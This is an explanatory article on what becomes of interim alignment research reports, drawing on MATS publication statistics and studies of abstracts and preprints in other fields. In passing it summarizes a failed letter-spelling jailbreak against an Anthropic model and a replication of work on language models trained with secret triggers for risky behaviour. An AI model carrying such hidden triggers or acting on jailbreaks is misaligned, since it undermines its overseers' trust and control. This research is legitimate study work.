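# What becomes of interim alignment research reports: completion, abandonment and correction

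## What an interim report is and what can become of it

An interim research report is a public post in which researchers give results from a project that they describe as unfinished. Some, but not all, have the words "interim research report" in the title. The form is common in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people want of them. Alignment researchers post these reports mainly on two linked websites, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, often with a promise that more will follow. Sometimes a full paper follows within months, but other reports stay online unchanged with no follow-up.

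### Where the reports appear

LessWrong's team describes it as an online forum and community for improving human reasoning and decision-making. It grew out of the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher. Many of its members decided years ago that AI would matter enormously for humanity's future, so the site has long hosted a lot of writing on alignment. In 2018 the same team launched the Alignment Forum, a narrower venue for researchers. The two sites share a database, and one post can appear on both.

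Anyone who joins LessWrong can try to post there, but the Alignment Forum is more selective. According to the AI Alignment Forum's 2021 FAQ, *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, some 50 to 100 members could post without review and could promote other people's posts from LessWrong. Everyone else had to submit work for a decision or hope that a member promoted it. The forum's staff described the vetting as heavy and wanted higher quality than on LessWrong, but they did not require finished work. As a rule of thumb, they welcomed anything a researcher would bring up with a colleague in the lab. They argued that publishing immediately and letting readers rate quality afterwards would serve a young field better than journals. Any detailed checking of results therefore comes mostly after publication. A post's presence on the Alignment Forum shows that a trusted person wrote it or thought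 it worth showing, but not that anyone reran the experiment.

### What a training programme asks for

Many of the people who post interim reports are trainees on short research programmes. One of the best known is MATS (which now stands for Machine Alignment Transparency and Security, according to its *Frequently asked questions*). It pairs fellows with experienced mentors for 10 to 12 weeks of full-time research, mostly in Berkeley and London. Its summer 2025 round had 98 fellows and 57 mentors. Fellows traditionally hand in a research plan about halfway through and present their work at a symposium at the end. *Applying to MATS*, a guide for applicants from January 2026, gives the same two milestones, a plan or proposal and then a poster, neither of which is a finished paper. Fellows can apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, and in recent rounds MATS accepted roughly 80% of those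 who applied.

At LASR Labs, in London, participants spend the first of 13 weeks weighing up possible projects, and then staff match them into teams of three or four. The teams have the other 12 weeks to write a paper and submit it as a preprint (a paper that goes online before peer review), to a workshop or to a conference. A team that keeps to this timetable finishes with a full paper, though not necessarily an accepted one, whereas a MATS fellow on schedule finishes with a poster, some results and perhaps a mentor who thinks the idea deserves another six months. A forum post is an obvious place for the fellow to publish those results.

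### The case for posting early, and the case against

The usual argument for posting early is speed. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how safety researchers came to publish outside academia. In it, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, puts the turnaround of even the fastest conferences at about three months. An entire MATS or LASR programme is that long. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center adds that people who expect human-level AI within two years may feel they have no time to spend on writing. On the forums, detailed discussion can start almost at once. Early comments are also more useful than late ones, because a critic who spots a missing control experiment in week ten can save the researchers a month of work, while one who spots it after publication can only write a rebuttal.

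Other results are too small for a paper. One appears in *Circuits Updates* (2025), part of a series of short notes from the interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic, which studies what goes on inside models. Brian Chen and Jack Lindsey had left a prompt out of a long paper on the inner workings of an Anthropic model. The prompt was a failed jailbreak, an attempt to trick the model into giving forbidden help, in this case by spelling out the word "bomb" letter by letter. They had expected it to be a useful midpoint between a successful jailbreak and a plain request. But the model seemed to refuse the spelled-out version more often than the plain one, and it refused even when the question was how to detect a bomb. Chen and Lindsey could not fully explain why. Anyone who plans to use a similar prompt as a comparison would want to know this.

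The trouble starts when other people repeat an interim result. Authors write "preliminary" at the top of a post, but a reader remembers that the method worked three times out of four and repeats the figure in a talk without saying it was preliminary. People then treat the tentative number as a finding, though no one has done another experiment.

Critics have also attacked the habit more broadly. *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* (2023), written anonymously by a group that included a technical safety researcher, criticized Conjecture, a London start-up with a policy of publishing quickly. It argued that Conjecture's bar for sharing work was so low that weak posts crowded out good ones and diluted standards in the field, and that its researchers did not make clear how strongly they believed a hypothesis or what evidence they had for it. It accepted exploratory posts but objected to isolated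 observations that nobody went on to test properly. Defenders of early posting answer that it is unfair to hold a preliminary post to the standard of a conference paper, which it was never meant to meet. That seems right as a judgment of the researchers, but it is less useful to someone who reads the post three years later and wants to know whether the result is true.

Fast feedback from people who share the authors' background will also tend to miss that a method already exists. Transformer describes a small, close-knit community, and reports complaints from researchers in natural language processing, the older academic field that studies how computers handle language, that newcomers to interpretability keep rediscovering existing methods. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, wrote in 2023 that safety researchers outside academia had given him these reasons for avoiding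 its venues: the people they wanted to talk to already worked with them, they did not know how to write machine learning papers, and they were too busy. These reasons are understandable, but none suggests that forum comments catch more errors than reviewers do.

In *An alignment journal coming soon*, Dan MacKinlay and Jess Riedel (2026) announced plans for a journal with paid reviewers, for work that deserves a more rigorous assessment than a blog post gets but does not suit a machine learning conference. They concede that forums are quick, but say that this speed generally means going without any certificate of quality. They planned to start with mostly conceptual and theoretical work and did not yet intend to take replications of experiments, so much of what trainees post would still have been assessed only in the comments.

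### How authors mark unfinished work

Most authors label their reports as interim, either in the title or in the opening lines. OpenAI uses the heading of its *Alignment Research Blog* to describe the posts as "informal updates" from its team. Anthropic's interpretability researchers are more explicit. At the top of the April 2025 and June 2026 issues of *Circuits Updates*, they ask readers to treat the results like a colleague's brief remarks about early experiments at a lab meeting, rather than like a mature paper.

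It is a good disclaimer, because most researchers know to check an idea they heard from a colleague at a lab meeting before building on it, though they may trust it enough to try it. The team also explains that some notes belong to lines of work on which it expects to publish more in the coming months, while others are minor points that will probably never become a paper. This distinction matters when counting abandoned projects, because a minor point with no sequel is not an abandoned paper if nobody planned one. But the disclaimer introduces the whole issue rather than each note, so readers often have to guess which kind a particular note is.

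### Activations and sparse autoencoders

Several of the reports with a traceable history concern the same interpretability tool, so it is easier to explain it once. A language model cuts text into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of thousands of numbers for each token, called the token's activation. In a toy model with only three numbers per activation, the activation for the word "Paris" at some layer might be (2.1, 3.0, 1.9), and nobody can tell what those numbers mean by looking at them.

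A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small second network that learns to rewrite such lists as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large set. Suppose the set has six directions, including (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0). Two times (1, 0, 1) plus three times (0, 1, 0) gives (2, 3, 2), which differs from the original list by only 0.1 in two places, and the other four directions get a weight of zero. Training pushes the SAE towards a close match with few non-zero weights, but not towards directions that mean something. Researchers hope the directions will be meaningful anyway, with (1, 0, 1) active on French things, say, and (0, 1, 0) on capital cities.

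They call these directions features, and the hope sometimes comes true. In the April 2025 issue, Chen and Josh Batson found plausible interpretations for six of the ten most frequently active features in a related kind of network with 30 million features.

The single research note in the June 2026 issue is also about SAEs. Kevin Der, Harish Kamath and Ben Thompson wrote it as trainees in the Anthropic Fellows Program. An ordinary SAE works on one token at a time, so even a short conversation produces thousands of active features for someone to read. The fellows instead averaged the activations over a whole turn of the conversation and trained an SAE on the averages. Claude Sonnet 4.6, acting as judge, chose the averaged features as a complete description of a turn 77% of the time. But when the task was to pick the right turn out of ten, the averaged features scored 74% and the ordinary ones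 95%.

The ordinary SAE is the baseline for judging this result. On the ten-turn task, 74% is well above the 10% expected from guessing but well below the ordinary SAE's 95%. The fellows report both SAE figures and explain that ordinary features often contain specific phrases from the original turn, which makes the turn easy to identify. A reader who remembers only the 77% will have a correct figure but the wrong impression of the result.

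### What can become of a report

Once a report is online, its history can include any of the following.

- Finished paper: the authors publish a full write-up, on the preprint server arXiv or at a workshop, conference or journal.
- Absorbed: the results go into a later work with another title or other authors.
- Announced stop: the authors say publicly that the project has ended, with or without reasons.
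- Silent drop: the project ends with no paper, no follow-up post and no statement.
- Correction: the authors say publicly that something in the report was wrong or has changed, often in an update notice, a dated note that they add to the old post.
- Withdrawal: the authors say that readers should no longer rely on a claim, or on the post as a whole.

One report can have several of these outcomes. A team can turn a post into a conference paper and find, while running the extra experiments, that a number in the post was wrong, which makes the report both finished and corrected. Another team can announce that it is stopping because its members found jobs, while everything it posted remains true. Whether a project was finished is therefore only weak evidence about whether its claims hold up, and vice versa.

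Corrections also vary widely in importance. Chen and Batson's note on frequently active features has an update notice from 2 May 2025, in which they thank the researcher Neel Nanda for pointing them to two recent papers on the same subject and compare their results with those papers. Nothing in the note had turned out to be false, but a simple count of update notices would give this one the same weight as a notice that retracts a main result.

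Silent drops are the hardest to identify, because a slow project can be as silent as an abandoned one. A MATS fellow might post at the end of the main programme, work through a 12-month extension and then wait three months for a conference, publishing nothing for about fifteen months while the project continues. Any count of silent drops therefore depends on how long a project must be silent to be included.

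No published count of what became of interim alignment reports appears to exist. The closest evidence is a pilot study of ten finished alignment papers in Navaie (2026), *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*. Nine of the papers had a substantive discussion of their limitations or remaining risks. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study (a deliberate attempt by outsiders to break the result) of its central claim. Navaie coded the papers alone, and with only ten papers, the 95% confidence interval for the share citing such a check runs from 0 to 27.8%. The measure also misses any replication published after the paper itself. Still, the pattern fits the forums, where alignment researchers are good at stating the limits of their work but checks by other people are much harder to find.

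A proper count could start from *lesswrong 260509*, a public dataset of 45,933 LessWrong posts on all subjects and 906,338 comments, with dates and scores. Somebody would have to pick out the interim reports and then trace what happened to each one. Much of that history is outside the forum, in papers with new titles and new lists of authors.

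## How many trainee projects reach publication

The best figures on completion come from MATS, which keeps a record of papers by its former fellows. In an analysis dated 10 May 2026, MATS (2026) compared this record with application forms and mentors' ratings, mainly to work out how to choose future fellows. *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, one part of the analysis, gives publication counts for five rounds, from winter 2023–24 to winter 2026.

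MATS numbers its rounds and adds ".1" for the extension phase, so 6.0 is the summer 2024 programme and 6.1 is its extension. The table lists each fellow once, under their latest phase, which separates fellows who stayed for the extension from those who left after the main programme.

| Round | Published, no extension | Published, with extension | All fellows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (winter 2023–24) | 14 of 26 (54%) | 19 of 25 (76%) | 33 of 51 (65%) |
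| 6 (summer 2024) | 26 of 42 (62%) | 31 of 33 (94%) | 57 of 75 (76%) |
| 7 (winter 2024–25) | 19 of 27 (70%) | 37 of 46 (80%) | 56 of 73 (77%) |
| 8 (summer 2025) | 10 of 21 (48%) | 47 of 75 (63%) | 57 of 96 (59%) |
| 9 (winter 2026) | 12 of 87 (14%) | none yet | 12 of 87 (14%) |

Across rounds 5 to 7, 146 of 199 fellows (73%) had at least one publication on record. The share fell to 59% in round 8 and 14% in round 9.

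The 73% measures how many people have a paper, rather than how many MATS projects became papers. A fellow who abandoned the MATS project and later published something unrelated may count as a success. The figure also leaves some people out. According to Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues, who reviewed the fifth round for MATS, that round had 63 participants, while the table has 51. Some of the missing 12 may have come back for a later round and been counted there. The share for round 5 would be 52% rather than 65% if none of the 12 ever published, and 71% if all of them did.

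### Recent fellows have had less time

The apparent collapse in round 9 mostly reflects how little time its fellows have had to publish. MATS warns that fellows from earlier rounds have had longer, and estimates the time available at about two years for round 6 and six months for round 9. The round 9 estimate is too high, because the closing symposium took place on 28 March, only 43 days before the date of the analysis (MATS, 2026). Even counting from the first day of the 12-week programme, the fellows had had about four months.

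That is enough time to put a preprint online if the experiments went well, but hardly enough to finish the experiments, write a paper, submit it to a conference and wait three months for a decision. Perhaps surprisingly, 12 of the 87 already had something on record (13, according to another table in the same analysis).

Round 8 is further along but also incomplete. Its main programme ended in the late summer of 2025, and 75 of its 96 fellows then went on to an extension. Anyone on a 12-month extension was still working when MATS did the count, so the 63% for this group is likely to rise.

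Weaker fellows could also explain the drop, but mentors' ratings do not suggest a decline in quality. MATS reports that the average rating stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 in every round from 6 to 9. Ratings are a crude measure, and mentors may grade each group against itself. Still, a fall in quality large enough to cut the publication rate from 77% to 14% in about a year should have left some sign.

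Most fellows who will ever publish seem to do so within a year or so of the main programme. If fellows kept producing first papers at a steady pace for years, round 5 would be well ahead of round 7, which finished a year later, but its rate is 65% against round 7's 77%. This evidence is thin, since the rounds differ in other ways and the record for round 5 has the gap described above. As a rough rule, though, the count for a round that ended less than a year ago is a poor guide to how many of its fellows will eventually publish.

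### Fellows who stay longer publish more

In rounds 5 to 7, 59 of the 95 fellows who left after the main programme published (62%), compared with 87 of the 104 who did an extension (84%). Fellows who did an extension published at a higher rate in all three rounds, with the gap ranging from 10 percentage points in round 7 to 32 in round 6.

Fellows tend to say that extra months turn unfinished projects into papers. When MATS followed up on the extension that ran from April to July 2024, almost all the fellows said they had stayed on to continue their research. They generally felt that the ten-week main programme had been long enough to build momentum but had left them far from publishable results. They used the extension to finish experiments and write up.

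MATS selects which fellows receive extensions. For the 2024 extension, fellows needed their mentor's endorsement, independent funding and a research plan that impressed outside assessors. Fifty applied and 36 were accepted. A fellow with a striking result in week ten has more reason to apply than one whose method has just failed, and also has an easier time getting the mentor's support and a better plan to submit. That fellow was also more likely to publish without an extension. Extension fellows would therefore have a higher publication rate than the main programme even if the extension did nothing for their research.

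Fellows' chances of publishing also differ before they arrive. MATS built a statistical model to predict from application data which fellows would later publish. Given one fellow who published and one who did not, the model gave the one who published a higher score 72% to 78% of the time, depending on the round, compared with 50% by chance. In rounds 8 and 9, the best single predictor was the applicant's earlier publication record. These results overstate the model's accuracy because MATS tested it on the same fellows used to build it. The samples were also small, and the 95% confidence interval for round 6 runs from 54% to 88%. Even so, some fellows who publish after MATS would probably have published wherever they went.

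Some fellows leave early for good reasons unrelated to a failed project. A fellow who gets a job at an AI company in week eleven, for example, may never write up the MATS work. MATS would be pleased about the job, but readers waiting for a follow-up to the fellow's forum post would be disappointed.

The 22-point gap probably reflects both extra time and selection, and the table doesn't show how much each contributed. It would be better to compare fellows who narrowly won an extension with those who narrowly missed one, since the two groups should have been about equally promising. Only 14 applications were rejected in 2024, so this comparison would need data from several rounds to be informative.

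### What alumni say about themselves

About five months after the 2024 extension ended, 18 of the 36 fellows answered a survey or gave interviews. MATS reported that around 75% had published their research in some form, which could be a paper, a forum post or code.

MATS gave two different accounts of how many fellows had work accepted at a conference or peer-reviewed. In the summary, it reported that 57% of those who had published had work accepted at a conference, which would be about 43% of all the fellows. In the body, it reported that around 57% of the total cohort had published a peer-reviewed paper. The arithmetic slightly favours the lower figure, because 8 out of 14 is 57%, no whole number out of 18 or 36 rounds to 57%, and 14 out of 18 is close to "around 75%". Both figures are weak evidence, since half the fellows did not take part and those who had not published may have been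 less likely to respond.

The later record lists a publication for 19 of the 25 fellows from this extension, or 76%. The close match with the survey's 75% doesn't confirm that figure, because the survey counted forum posts and code, and the later record allowed about 17 more months for publication.

An earlier survey, from the first half of 2024, covered the first four MATS programmes. It drew 72 responses, a response rate of 46%, which implies about 157 alumni in all. Of those who responded, 68% had published alignment research during or since MATS. Based on the survey alone, the share of all alumni who had published could be anywhere from 31%, if none of the non-respondents had, to 85%, if all of them had.

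A more basic problem with the 68% figure is that it includes LessWrong posts, the most common form of publication at 45%. Many of these posts could themselves be interim reports, so a fellow who posted early results and then dropped the project would count as having published. The figure is a sensible measure of whether MATS alumni share their work, but it is almost useless for learning how often early results become finished papers.

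MATS ran another alumni survey in the third quarter of 2025, and 106 of the responses could be matched to rounds 4 to 8. About 68 of those alumni (64%) reported a publication after MATS. About 35 (33%), or roughly half of those who had published, reported a paper at a top conference. MATS treats these results as upper bounds because successful alumni are more likely to reply.

Upper bound or not, for rounds 6 and 7 the survey agrees well with the publication record:

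| Round | Survey, third quarter of 2025 | Record, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 17 of 23 (74%) | 57 of 75 (76%) |
| 7 | 22 of 30 (73%) | 56 of 73 (77%) |
| 8 | 12 of 33 (36%) | 57 of 96 (59%) |

Round 8 fellows answered the survey during the main programme or soon after it, when about a third had something to report. By the following May, the record showed that well over half did. The survey and the record use different methods and cover different sets of people, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but the increase is what one would expect if the fellows needed more time. It also makes the 14% for round 9 look less alarming.

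### Fellows and reports are different units

Suppose every fellow starts three projects, posts an interim report on each, and has a 35% chance of turning each one into a paper. The chance that none becomes a paper is 0.65 × 0.65 × 0.65, or about 27%. So about 73% of fellows end up with at least one paper, which matches the figure for rounds 5 to 7, even though almost two-thirds of the reports never become papers. With two projects each, a 48% success rate per project gives the same 73%.

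These numbers are invented, and real projects do not succeed or fail independently. But they show how a programme could have a high completion rate for people and a low one for reports. Some fellows do have more than one successful project, since the median fellow in the round 6 extension had three publications on record. The record does not include how many projects they dropped.

Teamwork also complicates the count. All 87 fellows in round 9 contributed to the symposium's poster session, but MATS lists only 54 posters, or about 1.6 fellows per poster. If a team of four publishes one paper, that counts as four published fellows but only one published project. The 12 published fellows from round 9 could therefore represent 12 finished projects or as few as three or four.

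The count of fellows is the right figure for someone deciding whether to apply to MATS, because it approximates their chance of having a paper to show for it. A reader of an interim report needs to know the chance that this particular report has a follow-up, which the published figures do not give. That chance could be well below 73%. It could also be higher for reports that attract attention, because their authors have more reason to continue.

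### Other training programmes

Figures as detailed as those from MATS are hard to find for LASR Labs, SPAR, AI Safety Camp and Apart Research, which all bring new people into AI safety research. If LASR Labs published a count for each cohort, a high rate of finished papers would mostly show that teams had met the programme's requirement to submit one. Readers could learn little from it about what happens to a result that a trainee posts on a forum with no deadline for a paper.

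The programmes' figures also can't simply be added together, because two programmes could count the same paper if a researcher started the project on one and published it during the next. Of more than 600 current and former participants in nine fellowships, including MATS, 21.5% had done at least one other fellowship.

### Tracing the posts that carry the label

The simplest alternative to counting people is to find posts with "interim research report" in the title and see what came next. LessWrong's subject page for the *MATS Program* lists hundreds of posts, but only one has the phrase in its title, a July 2024 report on the goal-directedness of language models. The *Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs)* page has two more reports, along with a short update to one of them. A fourth report, on self-awareness in a language model, dates from 2025.

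| Report | Posted | What followed | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders, by Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge | 13 December 2022 | An update in April 2023, then a likely successor paper on 21 September 2023 | About 9 months to the paper |
| Activation plateaus in GPT-2 | 5 July 2024 | Two likely follow-up studies, on 6 and 25 September 2024 | 2 to 3 months |
| Goal-directedness of language models, by MATS fellows | 18 July 2024 | A likely successor paper, on goal drift | Under a year and a half |
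| Mechanisms of awareness | 2025 | An author planned further experiments | Open |

The update in the first row is a set of slides, *Minor sparse coding update*. Sharkey, Braun and Millidge (2023) posted it on 30 April but explain that they did the new work mainly in January and February. Forum readers would have seen no follow-up for four and a half months, although the team had gone back to the project within weeks.

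The goal-directedness report is the only one of the four on the MATS page, and its history is the most typical of a trainee project. The fellows, mentored by Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, wrote it four weeks into their work. They wanted to measure how well a language model can steer events towards a goal, partly because a model would have to be good at pursuing goals in general to pursue a hidden one of its own. They built two simulated settings, one where a model acted as a buyer and haggled over prices in 10 tasks, and another where it made business decisions under a budget in 12 tasks.

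The fellows tested two OpenAI models. In the business setting, GPT-3.5 Turbo did better than random choices, and GPT-4o did better than GPT-3.5 Turbo on most tasks. GPT-4o did badly when the most profitable choice was illegal or went against company values, perhaps because of its safety training. The fellows called the results uncertain and preliminary and asked for criticism.

The first feedback came after a couple of weeks, from a commenter who remarked that nobody else had given any. The commenter doubted that the tests added much to existing measures of what AI agents can do, and pressed the fellows to specify which kind of catastrophe they were trying to prevent. The fellows replied that they were now building longer-running tasks and expected first results within a few weeks.

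*Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, a conference paper by Arike, Donoway and colleagues, is the likely successor to the report. Goal drift is an agent's tendency to move away from its original objective over time, so the paper studies the longer-running behaviour that the fellows had said they would turn to. Three of its four authors list MATS as an affiliation, and the fourth is Hobbhahn. The shared mentor, programme and subject make it probable, but not certain, that the paper grew out of the report. If it did, the report was absorbed into a paper with a changed question and a title that no longer includes "goal-directedness".

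The report on awareness, *Interim Research Report: Mechanisms of Awareness*, is less settled. It builds on work by Betley and colleagues, who trained language models to prefer risky or safe options and found that the models could then describe their own attitude to risk without being trained to do so. *Mechanisms of Awareness* repeated this with Gemma 3 12B, a model whose inner workings researchers can examine directly, using 288 multiple-choice questions like "100 likes for certain, or a gamble on 1,000".

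They found that the behaviour changed because training had in effect taught the model to add one fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to its activations at a single layer. They could also learn the vector directly, without the usual training. *Interim Research Report* also gives evidence that the vector affects risky choices and self-descriptions at roughly the same layers, so both might depend on the same mechanism.

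A second part of the replication failed. Betley and colleagues had trained some models to take risks only when a secret trigger appeared, and found that these models could, to some extent, report having such a trigger. In the replication, the original model, which had no trigger, claimed to have one at least as often as the models that did. The report considers luck and model size as explanations, and a commenter suggested that the choice of risky and safe behaviour might explain the result.

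In the comments, one author agreed that the evidence for a shared mechanism was not conclusive and planned to try more complex kinds of self-awareness next, including another attempt at the secret triggers. The report names the experiments that a follow-up should contain, so searching for those experiments is a better way to find one than searching for the title.

Three of the four reports have likely successors, but the sample is far too small to establish a reliable rate. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 19% to 99%. The sample also depends on what the search found, and other reports with the same label may well exist under other subjects. Authors who call something an "interim research report" already see it as part of a larger project, so they may be more likely than most to finish.

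Many write-ups of unfinished projects are not labelled as interim reports. The LessWrong list of MATS posts includes *Early Experiments in Human Auditing for AI Control* from January 2025, *Preliminary Explorations on Latent Side Task Uplift* from April 2026, and a project summary posted "for feedback" in July 2025. LessWrong's *Interpretability (ML & AI)* page includes an "Intermediate Report" from an AI Safety Camp project. A full count of interim reports would have to include posts like these.

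Some unlabelled posts did lead to papers. A MATS post on how a neural network solves mazes went up in March 2023, and a paper with the same title followed seven months later. A July 2025 research note on how training a model's final answers can make its written reasoning a less faithful account of what it is doing seems to have become a paper in under four months. These pairs are easy to find because the paper exists. An abandoned project leaves only the first post, which looks the same as the first post of a project that is still going.

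Failing to find a successor does not prove that a project was silently dropped. The sequel may be under review, or it may have a new title, new authors or a narrower question, as the goal-drift paper appears to. The authors may also have said in a comment reply that they were stopping, which a search by title would not find.

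## What other fields have measured about finishing and correcting early results

Researchers in medicine, biology and computer science also share early results, and some have counted, years later, what came of the work. Their nearest equivalent to an interim report is the conference abstract, a short summary that researchers submit in order to present a study at a meeting. *Full publication of results initially presented in abstracts* (Scherer, Meerpohl and colleagues, 2018) pooled 425 earlier counts of what became of such abstracts, mostly in biomedicine. A smaller study, *The mysterious case of the disappearing pilot study* (von Klinggraeff, Ramey and colleagues, 2023), followed small trial runs of programmes meant to change people's health behaviour.

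Two other counts start from preprints. *Tracking the popularity and outcomes of all bioRxiv preprints* (Abdill and Blekhman, 2019) covers the first five years of bioRxiv, the largest preprint server for biology. *How many preprints have actually been printed and why* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2023) covers ten years of computer science preprints on arXiv.

| Early result | Sample | Time allowed | Published in full |
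|---|---|---|---|
| Conference abstracts, mostly biomedical (Scherer and colleagues) | 307,028 | At least 2 years | 37% |
| Pilot studies at two health conferences, 2006–2018 (von Klinggraeff and colleagues) | 791 | Roughly 2 to 14 years | 49% |
| bioRxiv preprints from 2013–2016 (Abdill and Blekhman) | Part of 37,648 | About 2 to 5 years | 67% |
| Computer science preprints on arXiv, 2008–2017 (Lin and colleagues) | 141,961 | About 1.5 to 11 years | 77% |

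The preprint rates are a poor guide to forum posts. An alignment team with a full manuscript on arXiv has already finished its paper, and the 77% measures only how often such manuscripts also pass peer review. Even for that, it is slightly too high, because Lin and colleagues included papers that were put on arXiv after publication. Researchers who have written only an abstract may still have experiments to run and nearly all of the paper to write, much like those who post interim results.

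That makes 37% to 49% a better starting point, though it could be wrong in either direction. Conferences reject some abstracts, and Scherer and colleagues found that accepted abstracts were 1.65 times as likely as rejected ones to reach full publication. Forum posts take less effort to write and often face lighter screening, so more of them may come from projects with poor prospects. But an arXiv preprint is easier to produce than a journal article, so completion could also be more common.

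Scherer and colleagues estimated that even after ten years, only 46% of abstracts have been published in full. They estimated 69% for randomized and controlled trials and 45% for other studies, perhaps because trials cost so much that people are reluctant to leave them unpublished. A trainee's ten-week project is more like the other studies than like a trial.

### Some of the missing papers exist

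All these rates depend on how thoroughly researchers looked for the finished version. Abdill and Blekhman used bioRxiv's own links between preprints and journal articles, which seem to rely heavily on matching titles. They then searched by hand for 120 preprints that bioRxiv did not list as published and found 45 in journals. If the same share of all unlinked preprints from 2013 to 2016 had been published, the true publication rate would be about 79% rather than 67%.

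Miura and Sakata (2026), in *Preprints Without Curation Are Increasingly Cited by Journals*, got almost the same answer with a different method. They looked for journal articles with the same first author as a preprint and a similar title. This raised the measured publication rate from 57% to 79% for bioRxiv and from 47% to 70% for arXiv as a whole, with at least two years allowed for publication. The rate stayed much lower on some other servers, at 51% for PsyArXiv (psychology) and 29% for OSF Preprints (all fields). Publication habits evidently differ a lot between fields, which is another reason not to apply the computer science figure to alignment.

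Changed titles account for part of the problem. Lin and colleagues trained a language model to recognize pairs of titles that belonged to the same paper, and estimated that about one in seven of the published preprints came out under a new title. The model was right on only 78% of its test pairs, so the estimate is rough. This method and Miura and Sakata's also require the later paper to include the original first author. A similar search for sequels to forum posts could easily put the share of finished projects ten or twenty percentage points too low.

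Figures on publication speed are also easy to misread. Among the bioRxiv preprints that reached a journal, half did so within 166 days and 90% within 346 days. Miura and Sakata cite this result as if 90% of all preprints reached a journal within a year, which contradicts their own publication rates. *How COVID-19 affected academic publishing*, a study of 17 million papers, found that 32% of all preprints from 2019 had been published after one year. An interim report should usually take longer than a preprint, since its authors have yet to write the manuscript.

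An unpublished result can still be useful. The typical unpublished preprint in Lin and colleagues' sample had one citation, compared with ten for the typical published one, and 37% of the unpublished preprints had none. But the sample also includes *ADADELTA*, a 2012 preprint on a method for training neural networks, which received more than 3,000 citations without appearing in a peer-reviewed venue. Some forum posts may have similar influence without an accompanying paper.

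### Which results get finished, and why authors stop

Across 45 of the counts in Scherer and colleagues' review, abstracts with positive results, meaning statistically significant ones, were 1.31 times as likely as the rest to reach full publication. At that ratio, if 40% of abstracts without a significant result were published in full, about 52% of those with one would be. The ratio was 1.17 when "positive" meant that the result favoured the experimental treatment.

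Von Klinggraeff and colleagues expected the same pattern in pilot studies but did not find it. The odds of publication were 1.17 times as high for abstracts that reported significant or positive results (95% confidence interval 0.81 to 1.70). That interval is wide enough to include a moderate effect, so the two findings don't necessarily conflict. Significance may also matter less in pilot studies, which researchers run mainly to learn whether a larger study is practical. Some interim reports have a similar purpose. Still, it is safer to assume that successes are overrepresented among the alignment projects that became papers, and that disappointing follow-up experiments are more likely to have gone unpublished.

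Of the 791 pilot abstracts, 547 included a statement that the results justified more research, but these were no more likely than the others to lead to a paper. Such a statement is close to a formality in a conference abstract. A forum author who names the next experiment has made a more definite commitment, so the finding may not apply there.

Most of the unpublished work never seems to reach a reviewer. Song, Loke and Hooper (2014), in *Why Are Medical and Health-Related Studies Not Being Published?*, reviewed 54 surveys of medical and health researchers. In the median survey, investigators had never submitted 85% of their unpublished studies to a journal. Von Klinggraeff and colleagues found a similar pattern, though they heard from only 20 researchers with unpublished pilot studies. Of these, 16 had intended to publish, and no more than five had submitted anything.

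Of the 20, 11 chose small samples as a reason, nine said other projects had taken over, and eight said they lacked time. Seven described problems with the team, such as students leading the writing, staff leaving, or the lead researcher moving to another university. *Bibliometric analysis and conversion rate of abstracts presented at the Brazilian Congress* summarizes a systematic review in which lack of time was the most common reason.

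Researchers who don't publish a study tend to deny that its results were the reason. In a survey for *What happens to qualitative studies initially presented as conference abstracts*, 39 of 139 respondents had not published their study, and most of the 39 said the findings had nothing to do with it. In two cases the main investigator had done the work for a Master's degree and then moved on. These answers are hard to reconcile with Scherer and colleagues' much larger sample, in which studies with positive results were published more often. One explanation is that researchers find time for exciting results and sincerely remember being too busy for the others.

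The staffing problems should affect trainees' interim reports in almost the same way, but the worry about small samples should matter less. Forum posts don't need a reviewer's approval, so researchers who drop an alignment project could at least post three paragraphs explaining what their last experiments found.

### Private doubts and public corrections

The most useful evidence on correction comes from psychology. In *Putting the Self in Self-Correction*, Rohrer, Tierney and colleagues (2021) asked 316 scientists from several fields whether they had ever lost confidence in one of their own published findings. 44% had, and another 14% weren't sure. But the loss of confidence was on the public record in only 17% of the reported cases, or about 24 people out of 139. Most of those 24 had disclosed it in a later paper, in a talk or on social media, where readers of the original article might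 never see it.

Just over half of those who had lost confidence blamed questionable research practices, such as trying several analyses and reporting the one that worked. Those who had kept their doubts private could give more than one reason:

| Reason for not going public | Share |
|---|---|
| Not sure enough about the loss of confidence | 68% |
| The finding had attracted little attention | 46% |
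| Concern for co-authors' feelings | 33% |
| No suitable place to publish the correction | 25% |
| Worry about how others would see it | 24% |

Rohrer and colleagues recruited through Facebook pages, mailing lists and Twitter, and warn that the sample is not representative. People with a regret to report may have been keener to answer, so the 44% figure for private doubt could be too high. But only 17% of that group, or about 7% of the sample, reported a public correction. The gap is large enough that private doubt would probably still be much more common than public correction in a representative sample.

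Forums give authors a place to publish corrections, since adding an update notice to the top of the original post takes a few minutes. But they do little about the two most common reasons for not publishing one, which are being unsure that the result is wrong and believing that nobody cares. That belief is even easier to hold about an old forum post than about an old journal article. Interim results have also been checked less than the findings in the survey, so there should be more for authors to doubt.

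The project also invited psychologists to sign public statements about findings they no longer trusted because of their own mistakes, and received 13. Julia Strand had reported that listeners needed less effort to follow speech in noise when they watched a circle that pulsed with the sound. While trying to repeat and extend the study, Strand discovered that the software had added a delay to the timer whenever the circle was absent, and that this delay had produced the whole effect. Ben Jones and Lisa DeBruine retracted a paper after a colleague who wanted to use their public data and code in a workshop noticed a problem with the statistical model.

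In both cases, somebody had a reason to go back to the work. A team that has dropped a project is unlikely to discover an error the way Strand did, and the colleague would have had a much harder time finding one without the data and code. An equally simple error could go unnoticed for years in an abandoned interim report with no code attached.

### Withdrawn and retracted papers

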